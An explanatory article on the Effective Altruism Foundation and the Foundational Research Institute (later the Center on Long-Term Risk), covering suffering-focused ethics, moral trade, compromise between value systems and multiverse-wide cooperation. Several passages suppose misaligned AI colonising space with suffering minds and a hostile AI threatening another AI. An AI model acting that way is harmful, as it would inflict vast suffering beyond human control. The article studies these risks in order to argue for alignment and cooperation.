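# The Effective Altruism Foundation and the Foundational Research Institute on moral trade and cooperation with other value systems

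## What were EAF and FRI, and what divided them from other altruists?

The Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) was a Swiss charity, active until 2025, whose main aim was to reduce suffering. The Foundational Research Institute (FRI), called the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) since 2020, was its research arm. Both belonged to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out by evidence and argument how to do the most good, and both gave preventing suffering priority over creating happiness. They also argued that people with this priority should help, and avoid harming, those with other value systems (the ultimate goals or moral views by which a person or group judges outcomes). This mattered in practice because EAF and FRI shared a small movement with people who wanted a future that EAF and FRI had reasons to fear.

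### From Basel to London

EAF grew out of two associations in Basel, Effective Altruism Switzerland and GBS Switzerland, the local chapter of a German secular humanist foundation. According to *ANBI Information*, EAF's disclosure page for its Dutch charity status, GBS Switzerland handed over its activities and funds in November 2015, and Effective Altruism Switzerland dissolved a month later. The new foundation worked from Basel and Berlin. Its purpose under its charter was to improve the lives of "as many sentient beings as extensively as possible", with poverty, animal suffering, international cooperation and future technologies as the main fields.

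The early projects were just as mixed. Raising for Effective Giving began in 2014 and persuaded professional poker players to donate. By EAF's own count, it raised over $14 million for charities and spent little more than $500,000. Sentience Politics launched ballot initiatives for animals in Swiss cities and became independent in 2017. Another team studied wild animal suffering. In 2016 EAF started a ballot initiative to increase the city of Zurich's development aid, and in November 2019 70% of voters accepted a counterproposal that raised the budget from about $3 million to about $8 million a year. Little of this set EAF apart from other effective altruists, many of whom also worked on poverty and animals.

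FRI, by contrast, studied the far future from the start. Volunteers founded it in July 2013. It spent $28,422 in 2014, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Transparency* page. Brian Tomasik was the most important founder for this subject. He had worked on Microsoft's search engine and had been publishing essays on how to reduce suffering since 2006. He wrote many of FRI's early papers, raised its entire 2015 budget, hired its first full-time employee and later remained as an advisor. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Team* page also lists as co-founders Jonas Vollmer, who went on to lead the organisation, and the psychologist Lucius Caviola. Lukas Gloor joined the work as a researcher in Berlin and wrote papers on what it means to give suffering priority and what someone who does so should work on.

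From 2016 FRI wrote increasingly about s-risks (suffering risks), which are risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. EAF then moved the rest of the organisation towards the same subject. It gave up its community building in the German-speaking countries in 2018, let the wild-animal project become independent in January 2019, and turned from public moral advocacy towards research. In its plans for 2020, EAF described its mission as building a global community of researchers and professionals who work on s-risks. By then it had moved its headquarters from Berlin to London, where a team of six hoped to recruit more easily and work with researchers in London and Oxford.

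The name changed on 6 March 2020. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR, 2020) explained that "Foundational Research Institute" had come to seem confusing and grandiose for such a small group, and that people easily mistook EAF for the Centre for Effective Altruism, a separate British organisation. The staff put the word "suffering" in the tagline rather than the new name because they had found that academics tended to associate it with direct charity or activism. EAF remained the legal entity until CLR became an independent British charity at the end of 2021. EAF went into liquidation in December 2024.

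### The quarrel over survival

In *The case for suffering-focused ethics*, Gloor (2016) uses the term "suffering-focused ethics" for all moral views that place primary or particular importance on preventing suffering. Such views need not hold that nothing else matters, and Gloor notes that most of them are pluralistic and leave room for other goods. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) now describes its position in similar terms on its *About us* page, where it holds that large amounts of happiness cannot easily outweigh extreme suffering.

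EAF and FRI were also longtermist, meaning that they considered affecting the long-term future a key moral priority. Far more beings may live in the future than have ever lived, so even a small influence on how it goes could matter enormously. Most other longtermists concluded that they should work on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. FRI's researchers agreed that the future could contain far more beings, but their main concern was different.

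The two kinds of risk partly overlap. LessWrong, a discussion site close to the movement, counts s-risks as a type of existential risk under the philosopher Nick Bostrom's original definition, since a future full of agony would also be a ruined one. But a civilisation could spread over many galaxies with nearly everyone flourishing and one being in a million living in torment. Most of humanity's potential would then be safe, yet there would be vastly more suffering than Earth has ever seen.

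The practical conflict starts with efforts to prevent human extinction. If humanity survives the coming centuries, it may settle other planets and then other star systems, and the number of minds could grow by many orders of magnitude. Extinction would prevent humans from doing this, so lowering the risk of extinction also makes space colonisation more likely, even when that isn't the goal.

Suppose a project lowers the chance of extinction by one percentage point. Its value is roughly 0.01 × V, where V is the expected value of the future if humanity survives. Someone who weighs happiness and suffering equally, and expects the future to contain more happiness than suffering, will think V is enormous and positive, and will consider few other projects as valuable. Someone who thinks severe suffering outweighs much larger amounts of happiness may think V is near zero or negative, in which case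 the project is not urgent and may even do harm. These two people can disagree about whether to fund the project even if they agree on all the facts about it.

FRI argued for the more pessimistic estimate in *Reducing risks of astronomical suffering*, first published in 2016 and later revised (Althaus and Gloor, 2019). Althaus and Gloor object that people tend to discuss the future as a choice between extinction and utopia, although survival does not guarantee utopia. They warn that colonisation, by humans or by an artificial intelligence (AI) with goals nobody intended, might produce astronomical amounts of suffering. They recommend working to improve the quality of the future instead of focusing exclusively on ensuring that there will be one. This does not amount to opposing survival, and a pluralist like Gloor could value survival for other reasons anyway.

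Both sides also wanted many of the same things, and safe AI is the clearest case. An AI far more capable than humans could wipe out humanity or cause suffering across a much larger region than humans have ever reached, or both. Sotala and Gloor (2017) argue in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* that such a system could cause either kind of catastrophe or help to prevent it, and that preventing s-risks is in the interest of many value systems. However, a summary of Tomasik's work in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Future Suffering & Macrostrategy* list leaves open whether controlled or uncontrolled AI would create more suffering, though it still recommends AI safety and policy as a field where altruists can have a positive-sum impact.

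Both camps also wanted fewer conflicts. EAF's 2019 research agenda, which used the Cold War as a historical warning, dealt mainly with threats and failed bargaining between powerful AI systems. A war between such systems would destroy much that everyone values. Yet EAF said that the two camps had collaborated little until 2018, and that its work on s-risks had received less attention than it could have.

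### Trade between moral views

People who agree about AI safety can still disagree about what should happen to the rest of the universe. Tomasik and others looked to trade to deal with such disagreements. The philosopher Toby Ord gave moral trade its standard treatment in *Moral Trade* (2015), defining it as "trade that is made possible by differences in the parties' moral views". In the simplest cases, the exchange leaves each party better off by its own moral view. If two charity directors swap a car for a website redesign, that isn't moral trade, even if their ethics differ, because the swap works due to their different needs.

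Ord's main example concerns two friends. Victoria is a vegetarian because of the suffering modern meat production causes. Paul gives 10% of his income to fight global poverty, thinks animals do not matter morally, and eats meat mostly because it is a bit more convenient. They agree that Paul will become a vegetarian and Victoria will start giving 1% of her income to fight poverty. Either can end the arrangement at any time, and once a year they ask each other how it is going.

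Neither has changed the other's mind. Paul would not give up meat for the sake of animals, but he will if it sends several hundred dollars a year to the poor. Victoria used to give about $100 a year to poverty charities and would not give 1% for that cause alone. She now roughly doubles her effect on animal suffering at a modest cost. Each gives up something they value little for something they value much more.

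Victoria and Paul have fairly compatible values, which makes their case easy. Ord's second example is closer to the quarrel over survival, because the parties want opposite things. Rebecca is about to give $1,000 to a gun rights charity and Christopher $1,000 to a gun control charity, and the donations would largely cancel out. Both like Oxfam, so they agree to give it the $2,000 instead. The deal can still appeal to both if each somewhat overrates their own side. If each believes their own campaigners are twice as effective as the other side's, each sees the two opposed donations as worth a net $500 to their own cause. Each would still prefer giving the $2,000 to Oxfam as long as they think a dollar there does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar to their own campaign.

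The main practical obstacle is trust, which Ord divides into two problems. Victoria has to believe that Paul has stopped eating meat, which she can check now and then. She also has to believe that he would not have stopped anyway, which she cannot verify and Paul himself may not know. This second problem is smaller between friends who trust each other's sincere judgement and over short periods such as a year, but neither condition holds for bargains about the far future.

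Tomasik had already applied similar reasoning to the far future, and quoted an early proposal by Ord for cancelling out opposed donations. *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (Tomasik 2013) opens with an example of two groups in conflict. Deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are, including the suffering in them, while animal welfarists want to reduce that suffering drastically, even if most wild habitats disappear. Both are racing to build the first artificial general intelligence, and the winner will impose its values on everything within reach. Each side values total victory at 100 and defeat at 0. They are equally strong, so each has a 50% chance of winning and an expected value of 50.

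The two sides could compromise instead. Perhaps the ecologists care more about the diversity of species than the number of organisms, and more about large, majestic animals than termites. The welfarists could offer to remove 60% of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists would miss least, such as insects that the large animals don't depend on. They could keep some of every species and add lifelike robots or simulations of wildlife without the suffering. Tomasik supposes that each side would find this about 60% as good as total victory, so each would get 60% for certain instead of an expected 50%.

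The extra ten points come from the order in which the two sides make concessions. The frontier is the curve through the best achievable combinations on a graph with the welfarists' satisfaction on one axis and the ecologists' on the other. A fight can only give expected values on the straight line between the two total victories, which means 50 each if the odds are even. The frontier bulges outward above that line (it is "concave") because each side can give up the things it cares about least before the things it cares about most.

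For illustration, Tomasik uses the formula E = 100 − W²/100, where E is the ecologists' value and W the welfarists'. Raising W from 0 to 10 lowers E by one point. Raising W from 90 to 100 lowers E by 19, because by then the ecologists have only their most treasured ecosystems left to lose. The two sides do equally well at about 62 each. If the frontier were a straight line, so that every gain for one side meant an equal loss for the other, they would gain only certainty from a settlement.

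Compromise can also benefit both sides when one is stronger, which matters for a group as small as the suffering reducers. Tomasik works out a case in which the ecologists have an 80% chance of winning. Both sides would accept many different settlements, so he picks one using the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of their gains. The welfarists get about 34, compared with an expected 20 from fighting, and the ecologists get about 88, compared with 80. The welfarists still get much less because the settlement reflects each side's power rather than fairness.

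The same reasoning might apply to space colonisation. Tomasik had "significant reservations" about it but was willing to let others pursue it because they cared about it a lot, and he hoped that in return they would maintain safeguards against future suffering. People who want to fill the cosmos with flourishing life could probably maintain such safeguards while giving up little of their own goal, and people who mainly want to prevent suffering don't need most of the stars. The frontier would then bulge strongly, though how strongly is a guess. Tomasik chose the figures in the ecologists' case to make a point, and anyone who doubts that safeguards would hold across a galaxy for millions of years will see much less room for a deal.

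## Why would anyone help values they reject?

Tomasik's answer is mostly self-interest, if self-interest includes a person's moral goals. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik argues that compromise makes sense even for people who are apprehensive about what the other side wants or give it no moral weight. Such an argument can't hold everywhere, because it depends on what the two sides want, how strong they are and how far they can trust each other.

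### When bargains pay

As in the ecologists' case, each side's share of a settlement depends on its power, because no side will accept less than it expects to get by fighting. Tomasik cites the political scientist James Fearon's observation that two states with perfect information should always prefer negotiation to war and settle on terms that roughly match each side's odds of winning. Animals will affect the settlement only if some group with power cares about them, even though a suffering reducer may count every animal equally.

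The power a group may gain later also matters. The movement to reduce wild animal suffering is small, but Tomasik thinks it could grow a lot, so he would not settle early for too little. He compares it to a startup deciding whether to sell. Waiting can also go wrong, as when Groupon turned down $5.75 billion from Google in 2010 and had a market value below that by 2012.

Risk aversion strengthens the case for a deal. Suppose an egoist wants one immortal copy of herself and has little use for the rest of the universe. Her chance of winning a fight for everything is tiny, but almost any settlement could give her one copy. Only one side needs to be risk-averse for both to gain, as when an insurance company sells a policy to a customer. Suffering reducers are similar to the egoist because they mainly need some computing power to work out how to reduce suffering. They could give up stars and planets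 they might otherwise have controlled, and in return ask other factions to use slightly less efficient algorithms that don't suffer.

A faction that values each additional galaxy as much as the last gains nothing from certainty alone. In Tomasik's example, a machine that wants only paperclips and has twice the power of a rival that wants only staples is indifferent between a guaranteed two thirds of all resources and a two-thirds chance of getting everything. Such factions can still trade if they need different things, as when one wants planets for their iron and the other wants stars for their energy. People who think twice as many happy lives are twice as good are close to this case, so a bargain between them and suffering reducers would have to rest mainly on the two sides wanting different things, such as territory and safeguards.

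Increasing returns can defeat the argument for compromise. An agent might think the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size. If M is all the matter within reach, a 50% chance of getting all of it is worth M²/2, while a guaranteed half is worth only (M/2)² = M²/4, so this agent would rather fight. Tomasik thinks such agents are rare but advises caution about the possibility.

Some people also refuse to bargain over what they hold sacred. In disputes over abortion or holy land, an offer of money tends to make them less willing to compromise. They are more open to trading one sacred value for another, so a deal that doesn't involve money may still be possible.

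Verification is even harder on the scale that interested Tomasik. He imagines a congress at the centre of the Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies 110 million light-years across. Digital representatives would need up to 55 million years to arrive, and their decisions would take as long to travel back. A trillion years would leave time for about 10,000 rounds, but a galaxy that broke the agreement could destroy the inspectors. Tomasik therefore thinks the easiest time to divide the universe is before the first probes leave. Even then, the deal would last only if the machines kept their goals for billions of years while they learned and changed, which he considers very hard.

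### Would people accept a moral trade?

None of these cosmic difficulties applies to Ord's proposal that opposed donors redirect their money to a cause they both like. Yet Tomasik had not heard of any organisation that arranged this. He suggests several possible reasons. Each side may overrate its own campaigners, or the weaker side may not want to admit that a one-to-one swap would be unfair. The donations may not cancel out exactly, since Planned Parenthood, for example, provides medical services as well as lobbying. And some people may donate to show which side they are on, which a swap would prevent.

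*Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?*, an early draft from 2025 by the political scientist Krzysztof Pelc, describes one attempt at moral trade, a platform called RePledge that a tax law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles planned for the 2012 presidential election. The Federal Election Commission approved the platform, but the professor never raised the money to run it. To learn who might have used it, Pelc put similar offers to about 4,300 Americans in two survey experiments before the 2024 election.

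In the first experiment, 2,244 respondents imagined having $100 for a political cause and meeting "Taylor", who was about to give $100 to the opposite cause. In the scenario, a friend suggested that both give to a charity they liked instead, such as a children's hospital. Pelc randomly assigned half the respondents a version about Democrats and Republicans and the other half a version about abortion. The deal appealed to 86.2% in the party version and 73% in the abortion version. About a quarter of all respondents said their main concern was distrust of Taylor, more than chose any other named reason.

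Pelc also had some respondents read a short text about vote trading in Congress, expecting it to make moral trade seem more normal. The text instead made them less willing to agree, especially if they judged actions mainly by duties and rules. Pelc suspects the comparison reminded people of what they dislike about political deals.

Pelc made the second experiment a harder test. It ran from 1 to 4 November 2024, in the last days of the campaign, with 2,139 participants, all Democrats or Republicans. The alternative cause was the conservation of public parks. About 83% still agreed, although strong partisans were less willing than moderates (78% against 88%). Respondents were about equally willing whether Pelc described the opponent as moderate or strongly committed. In theory, a more committed opponent should make the deal more attractive, because stopping that person's donation is worth more.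 Pelc suggests that dislike of strong opponents may have cancelled out the extra appeal, but respondents may also have paid little attention to the description.

These numbers are high, but the money was hypothetical. Someone who would never have given $100 to a party loses nothing by agreeing to give it to a hospital instead. Strong partisans are more likely to be real donors, and they were more reluctant. The question also made each promise conditional on the other person doing the same, a condition that a real platform would have to enforce. So the surveys are decent evidence that most people don't find moral trade repugnant, but much weaker evidence that they would take part in it.

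Some also hoped that trading might make opponents like each other more. The draft found a small effect in that direction, but it was not statistically significant. In the abstract of a later version, *Moral Trade Under Polarization*, Pelc is more optimistic and suggests that moral trade may foster political tolerance.

### Help without a deal

Groups in the same movement usually decide how much to help or hinder each other without negotiating. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reasons to Be Nice to Other Value Systems* (2014), Tomasik shows how the obvious way of deciding can leave everyone worse off.

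His example is a university fair where altruistic groups present their work. One group promotes the text editor Emacs, and another promotes its rival Vi, which the Emacs group considers harmful. If the Emacs group spends its time organising the fair, each group gets 10 email signups. If it works on its own booth, it gets 15 signups and Vi gets none. The Emacs group thinks each Vi signup does half as much harm as an Emacs signup does good, so organising is worth 10 − 5 = 5 and the booth is worth 15. On these numbers, it should work on its booth instead of organising the fair.

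But the Vi group faces the same choice and can make the same calculation. If both groups help with the organising, each gets 20 signups, for a value of 20 − 10 = 10. If both work on their booths, each gets 15 signups, for a value of 7.5. If only the Emacs group helps, it gets 10 signups and the Vi group gets 25, so the Emacs group's value is −2.5 and the Vi group's is 20. The table gives the Emacs group's value first.

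| | Vi helps organise | Vi works on its booth |
|---|---|---|
| **Emacs helps organise** | 10, 10 | −2.5, 20 |
| **Emacs works on its booth** | 20, −2.5 | 7.5, 7.5 |

Whatever Vi does, Emacs is 10 points better off working on its own booth. It gets 20 instead of 10 if Vi helps, and 7.5 instead of −2.5 if Vi doesn't. The same is true for Vi, so both work on their own booths and get 7.5 each. If both had helped, each would have got 10. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting (here, refusing to help) whatever the other does, yet both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. The plain signup numbers have the same structure, so hostility between the groups isn't the cause.

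Too much hostility would remove the reason to cooperate, though. Suppose each group considers a signup for the other group w times as bad as a signup for itself is good. Tomasik uses w = ½. Mutual help is then worth 20 × (1 − w) to each group, and separate booths are worth 15 × (1 − w). Mutual help is better if w is below 1, the two options are equal at w = 1, and separate booths are better above that. The example therefore supports cooperation between groups that dislike each other's work, but not between groups whose aims are exact opposites.

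Tomasik draws a general rule from this: people should help other value systems when they can help significantly with little sacrifice, and should forgo small gains that would significantly harm them. The rule applies more strongly the more powerful the other value system is. If the groups behind it defect, people should stop helping until those groups cooperate again.

Most of Tomasik's reasons for the rule depend on somebody noticing. The fair may take place again next year, and the Vi group will remember what happened. In Robert Axelrod's tournaments of repeated prisoner's dilemmas, the successful strategies never defected first but did retaliate. People also feel gratitude and often return a favour even when they have nothing to gain. Outsiders hear about who is fair-minded. Each act of cooperation also strengthens the norm a little, and each defection weakens it for everyone. Tomasik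 quotes research on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which many formerly reluctant states joined in the 1980s and 1990s as membership became expected.

Other reasons, such as moral uncertainty, would apply even if nobody found out about the help. Anyone would have had different values with different genes and a different upbringing, and might change their mind after hearing a better argument, so what others believe is some evidence about what one would believe on reflection. Tomasik treats this as an additional reason and thinks the other arguments are strong enough without it. A utilitarian might also think it is bad when people's wishes go unfulfilled, but Tomasik considers this reason too weak on its own, because animals and future generations vastly outnumber the humans alive today.

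### Is it all right to cheat in secret?

The stronger reasons for helping apply only when others can observe it, but Tomasik argues that people should not harm other value systems even when they expect nobody to find out. One slip could ruin a reputation, and deceivers may give themselves away without realising it, so it is safer to really want to help. He admits that there may be "a little bit of faith" in this, but points out that almost every culture has something like the Golden Rule, which would be odd if it were a bad policy.

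This argument is stronger in some situations than in others. Secret cheating is worthwhile if the gain is larger than the chance of discovery multiplied by the loss that discovery would bring. In a small movement whose members work together for decades, people will hear about a betrayal sooner or later and the cheater will lose a lot, so Tomasik is probably right. But if one faction has already won control of the future, nobody is left to punish it, so it would lose almost nothing by cheating. The popularity of the Golden Rule gives it little reason to cooperate either, because people developed the rule while living among neighbours who could retaliate.

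He is more definite about honesty. He thinks nobody has to cooperate all the time, but people who decide not to shouldn't go out of their way to hide it. He considers the duty not to act against other value systems weaker than the duties not to lie or steal, partly because nobody can avoid doing so entirely.

Tomasik also concedes that niceness can fail even when others can see it. He gives the example of Barack Obama, who he thinks repeatedly made concessions to Republicans and got nothing back. Cooperation among many parties is harder to rescue than cooperation between two, and checking whether a large organisation has changed its policy in return for a favour can take more effort than the favour was worth. Others may also give the helper no credit because they assume the helper cares about their cause. Helping whenever the benefit to others exceeds what the helper gives up would make sense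 if all favours were reliably repaid, but they aren't, and Tomasik gives no formula for deciding where to stop.

His main safeguard is to stop helping those who defect, but it isn't always clear who is defecting. Someone who funds work against human extinction is only pursuing their own goals, yet a suffering reducer may think the work does harm. Tomasik's bargain over space colonisation at least places demands on both sides. In return for acceptance of their plans, the colonisers should work harder to prevent suffering and concentrate on making colonisation more humane and better governed rather than more likely. No one had agreed to these terms on behalf of either side, so each would have to judge for itself whether the other was keeping to them.

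### Cooperation across the multiverse

Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, offers a reason to help that doesn't depend on an observer. Suppose 20 people who reason alike each receive a letter and cannot communicate. Anyone who cooperates gives each of the others $2, and anyone who defects gets $5 for themselves. If all cooperate they get $38 each, and if all defect they get $5 each. Whatever the others choose, a person gets $5 more by defecting. But people who reason alike will probably choose alike, so one person's decision to cooperate is evidence that the rest will cooperate too. Douglas Hofstadter, who devised the original game, called this reasoning superrationality. Oesterheld applies it to a universe, or a multiverse of many universes, so large that it probably contains many beings who reason as we do but want different things. A suffering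 reducer who helps other value systems here gains evidence that similar reasoners elsewhere are helping to reduce suffering, even though they can never meet or communicate.

If the argument works, it also gives a better reason not to cheat secretly. Pretending to help would be evidence that distant reasoners are only pretending too, so Oesterheld concludes that only sincere attempts count. He doesn't expect the argument to matter much between humans on Earth, because they are fewer and less alike than the distant reasoners and can usually reward or punish each other directly. When Hofstadter tried the game on 20 friends and colleagues, 14 defected, and some of the six who cooperated did so for unrelated reasons.

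Many philosophers would reject the first step. Causal decision theory holds that people should consider only what their actions cause, and a choice on Earth causes nothing in an unreachable galaxy. In a survey that Oesterheld cites, about 30% of professional philosophers took the causal side in the best-known test case, and about 20% took the other. Gloor replies in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Commenting on MSR, Part 1* (MSR is multiverse-wide superrationality) that no mysterious influence is necessary. If two deterministic reasoners use the same procedure on the same problem, supposing that they reach opposite answers would be contradictory.

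That reply is strongest for exact copies, so probably the main objection is that a person's decisions may be strongly linked only to those of near-copies, who would mostly share that person's values and so have nothing to trade. Oesterheld replies that a way of making decisions is compatible with almost any set of goals. For instance, Tomasik and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky agree that non-causal considerations matter but have very different values. The links also don't have to be strong. If one person's cooperation makes each of a billion others 1% more likely to cooperate, that means 10 million more cooperators. This makes the idea harder to dismiss, but nobody can measure the real figure, and Gloor calls the assumption that similar reasoners have different goals "far from trivial".

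In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Commenting on MSR, Part 2*, Gloor asks what people should do if the idea is right. He points out that the participants would be in very different positions, which matters because the argument depends on them facing similar decisions. Values differ in how common they are and how easy they are to benefit, and some people know much more than others about what their partners want. People whose priorities conflict with those around them may also think about cooperation more often and find it more attractive, and suffering reducers in a movement mostly devoted to survival fit that description.

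An ideal reasoner would combine all the participants' values into one goal, weighted so that everyone gained equally, and then pursue that goal. Gloor advises readers not to try this, because they would have to know every value system in the multiverse and what each participant was best placed to do. He recommends simple rules instead, and his basic example nearly matches Tomasik's rule. He also suggests focusing on value systems found on Earth, looking for projects that many of them support, and perhaps spending an hour each month thinking about how to help a value system chosen at random.

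Simple rules make it easier for people to fool themselves about which rule actually guides them, which Gloor calls "superrationalizing". Members of a majority might decide to support whatever most value systems like, a rule that also favours their own projects. If everyone chose rules this way, minorities would get little or nothing. A minority can make the opposite mistake by working on the majority's project, which does nothing for its own values, and trusting that others will be just as considerate in return. But if its members never look for ways to help neglected values, they have no reason to expect distant reasoners to do so.

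Gloor was not convinced that the idea should much affect what people do. The subject is now called "evidential cooperation in large worlds", and the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview* of it does not include it among the organisation's current research priorities.

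## How did the norm change what EAF did and said?

Suffering reducers who followed Tomasik's rule had to compromise most on space colonisation. In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, Tomasik (2011) estimates a probability of about 70% that colonisation by humans or their descendants would cause more suffering than it prevents. He leaves happiness out of the estimate. Settlers might take wild animals to other planets, scientists might simulate evolution in enough detail that the simulated animals feel pain, and advanced AI systems might run on learning algorithms that suffer. Humans might also rescue suffering creatures elsewhere, but nobody has found any yet, and Tomasik doubts that many people would support such missions.

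He still advises suffering reducers against trying to stop colonisation, because someone will probably keep developing the technology, and whoever does will end up with most of the world's power. Opposing colonisation outright would have a tiny chance of complete success. Accepting it in return for safeguards, as he proposes, would have a better chance of preventing an appreciable part of the suffering, for example if the colonisers agreed not to spread wildlife or run painful simulations. This bargain would also be better in the other 30% of cases, in which colonisation reduces suffering and its opponents would be working against their own goal.

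Some of Tomasik's uncertainty comes from aliens, who might colonise our part of the universe if nobody from Earth does. Suppose alien colonisation causes one unit of suffering, and colonisation guided by human values causes half a unit. Suppose also that human values have only an even chance of staying in control, and that colonisation from Earth is otherwise as bad as the alien kind. The expected harm of colonisation from Earth is then 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75. It is better than staying only if the chance that aliens would otherwise come is above 75%, which Tomasik finds hard to believe. But the inputs are guesses, and different numbers could reverse the answer.

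Tomasik also worried that suffering reducers might become a "despised group". People sometimes smear critics of technology by associating them with the Unabomber, and a few violent activists can hurt the reputation of everyone who cares about animals. He says he resisted the idea of cooperating at first, and credits Carl Shulman, another writer on the long-term future, with persuading him.

### What is cooperation worth?

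In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *A Lower Bound on the Importance of Promoting Cooperation* (2014), Tomasik tries to estimate the value of work for international cooperation. He imagines two superpowers racing to build the first strong AI. Future suffering will be X if one wins and 1.02X if the other does, so with even odds the expected amount is 1.01X. He supposes that a compromise would reduce this to 1.009X, or by about 0.1%.

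He then multiplies this by the chance of everything else that has to happen:

- Humanity survives other dangers for the next few centuries (40%) and builds strong AI (20%).
- The AI takes on human values (5%) and keeps them indefinitely (5%).
- Nations would by default race each other to build it (10%), and enough work on cooperation would turn the race into a compromise (10%). "Enough" means 10 billion years of work, or one in a hundred working adults for 200 years.
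- The difference between the two countries' values would have lasted (10%).

Tomasik thinks such work has a 65% chance of helping and a 35% chance of doing equal harm, so he also multiplies by the difference, 0.3. By this estimate, one year of one person's work prevents about 6 × 10⁻²¹ of future suffering. He puts the expected suffering that people today can influence at 10²⁵ years, so each year of work prevents 60,000 years of suffering. At a salary of $150,000, that is about 150 days of suffering prevented per dollar.

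Tomasik did not want anyone to compare this figure with ordinary estimates of what a charity achieves per dollar. He calls his inputs noisy and arbitrary. One is the probability that people today really can affect so vast a future, and he shows that raising it from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁵ makes the result 100,000 times larger. Even calling the figure a "lower bound" is generous, because the result would be zero if work on cooperation were as likely to do harm as good. His better argument, which doesn't need the calculation, is that most future suffering may come from something nobody has thought of yet, and a peaceful, tolerant society would be better placed to deal with it.

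### Gloor's order of priorities

In 2018 Gloor worked out what people with these concerns should fund or work on. He calls a value system "downside-focused" if following it in practice mainly means making bad outcomes less likely, and "upside-focused" if bringing about very good outcomes matters more. As a rough guide, he counts a view as downside-focused if it holds that reducing extreme suffering is 100 or perhaps 1,000 times more important than creating the best possible happiness.

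Gloor illustrates the difference with two kinds of future. In 10% of futures, life continues on Earth much as it is now. In another 10%, civilisation spreads through space and fills it with suffering. Turning every future of the first kind into a paradise would prevent far less suffering than lowering the chance of the second kind by one percentage point, because the second kind is so much larger. Althaus and Gloor therefore hold that, on suffering-focused views, people should address s-risks before extinction risks.

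Preventing extinction makes colonisation more likely, which counts against it on downside-focused views. Gloor thinks survivors of a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic would probably rebuild, and guesses that 80–93% of such catastrophes would only delay colonisation. Preventing all of them would therefore make colonisation just 10–20% more likely. It would also spare the world a second attempt at civilisation, which might go worse than the first because of worse values or a more dangerous balance of power. Gloor tentatively thinks the higher chance of colonisation outweighs this benefit, which would make preventing these catastrophes unpromising and possibly harmful on downside-focused views. There is little evidence on how a rebuilt civilisation would behave.

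AI is different because an AI that wiped out humanity would probably colonise space itself. It might create enormous numbers of minds as workers or in simulations, with no reason to care whether they suffered. AI alignment, the attempt to give AI systems the goals their designers intend, could prevent this. The danger for downside-focused people is a near miss, in which an AI almost understands human wishes. It might try to create as many happy minds as possible and get happiness wrong. A hostile AI might also threaten such an AI with outcomes that humans hate, which would be pointless against one that didn't care about those outcomes.

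Gloor concludes that, on downside-focused views, alignment work is roughly neutral or slightly positive if researchers give little attention to the worst failures, and strongly positive if they give them a lot. He favours systems that humans can still correct after switching them on. He also strongly recommends work on AI policy, because avoiding a race between developers would help nearly everyone. So people with downside-focused and upside-focused views could work together on AI without first agreeing on whether the future is worth having.

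Upside-focused and downside-focused people need to cooperate on the projects they disagree about. Gloor advises people to give more weight to projects that help other widely held value systems and less to projects that harm them. A shared portfolio would consist mostly of things both camps want, such as AI safety and better international relations. It could also include preventing pandemics and nuclear war, which matters enormously to upside-focused people and to nearly everyone who wants to stay alive. In return, some of the money and effort should go to reducing s-risks, to offset the expected harm from preventing these catastrophes. Gloor also says that downside-focused people should never try to make extinction more likely.

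Gloor limits this concession. Some altruists argue that anyone unsure about ethics should put survival first, because later generations can reflect carefully and then decide whether to colonise space. He replies that a future run by careful, compassionate people is the least worrying kind. He expects most future suffering to come from scenarios in which such people lose control, and leaving the decision to them does nothing to prevent that.

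### From persuasion to research

EAF's own priorities moved in the same direction. In its plans for 2018, EAF still called FRI a "research and advocacy project", and the first two research topics were about ethics, including how ordinary people and effective altruists weigh happiness against suffering. A year later, EAF planned to study how AI systems make decisions and bargain, how to make them fail safely, and how to make existing alignment approaches more robust.

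The Effective Altruism Foundation later said that it had repeatedly asked others in the movement for feedback, and in response had decided to do less public moral advocacy and more research on s-risks. It encouraged others who worried about s-risks to do the same. But it also said it considered the research more pressing anyway, so it is hard to tell how much difference the feedback made. The criticism it had reported in 2018 was about presentation, with concerns that its research was often too long and broad and might strike people as absurd.

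Tomasik's norm allowed EAF to keep trying to persuade people. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik asks whether a campaigner against the death penalty makes society better off or merely moves support from one side to the other. He thinks it depends on the method. Evidence and good arguments leave open-minded listeners better informed, which most of them welcome, but if the campaigner uses deceptive pictures or smears, the listeners lose as much as the campaigner gains. Two lobby groups that both use such tactics would do better to make a deal like the one between Ord's gun donors.

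Some people don't want anyone to change their minds, however good the argument, just as Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill because he knows he would then kill people. Tomasik accepts that persuading such people harms them by their own standards, even when their views are terrible. His example is a farmer who supports slavery and regards every argument against it as underhanded. Opponents of slavery have so much more power than the farmer that any compromise would favor them almost entirely, but they might offer him a couple of shirts in exchange for the chance to persuade him.

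FRI's essays on ethics were mostly open argument for readers who had chosen to read them, so they were acceptable by Tomasik's standard. EAF worried more narrowly about what a few of those readers might do.

### The two guidelines

Vollmer, Torges and colleagues (2019), in *EAF's Guidelines for Discussing Astronomical Stakes*, describe three beliefs that they consider dangerous in combination:

1. On its current course, the future will probably contain more bad than good.
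2. People should always maximise expected value from their own narrow perspective, even against common sense and the views of most other people.
3. People should take their explicit beliefs and goals literally and look for unconventional ways to act on them.

Someone who holds all three beliefs might conclude that they should help bring about human extinction, or obstruct the people trying to prevent it. EAF already discouraged the second belief, and it did not want to discourage the third, which it regarded as a core idea of effective altruism. EAF's own work could easily spread the first, so it proposed to promote that belief less.

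Vollmer and colleagues argue that a violent attempt would be wrong, would probably fail or backfire, and might increase suffering. They add that even the suspicion that suffering reducers supported such violence could shut them out of work on AI alignment and drive away donors and recruits. Like Tomasik, they feared becoming a despised group.

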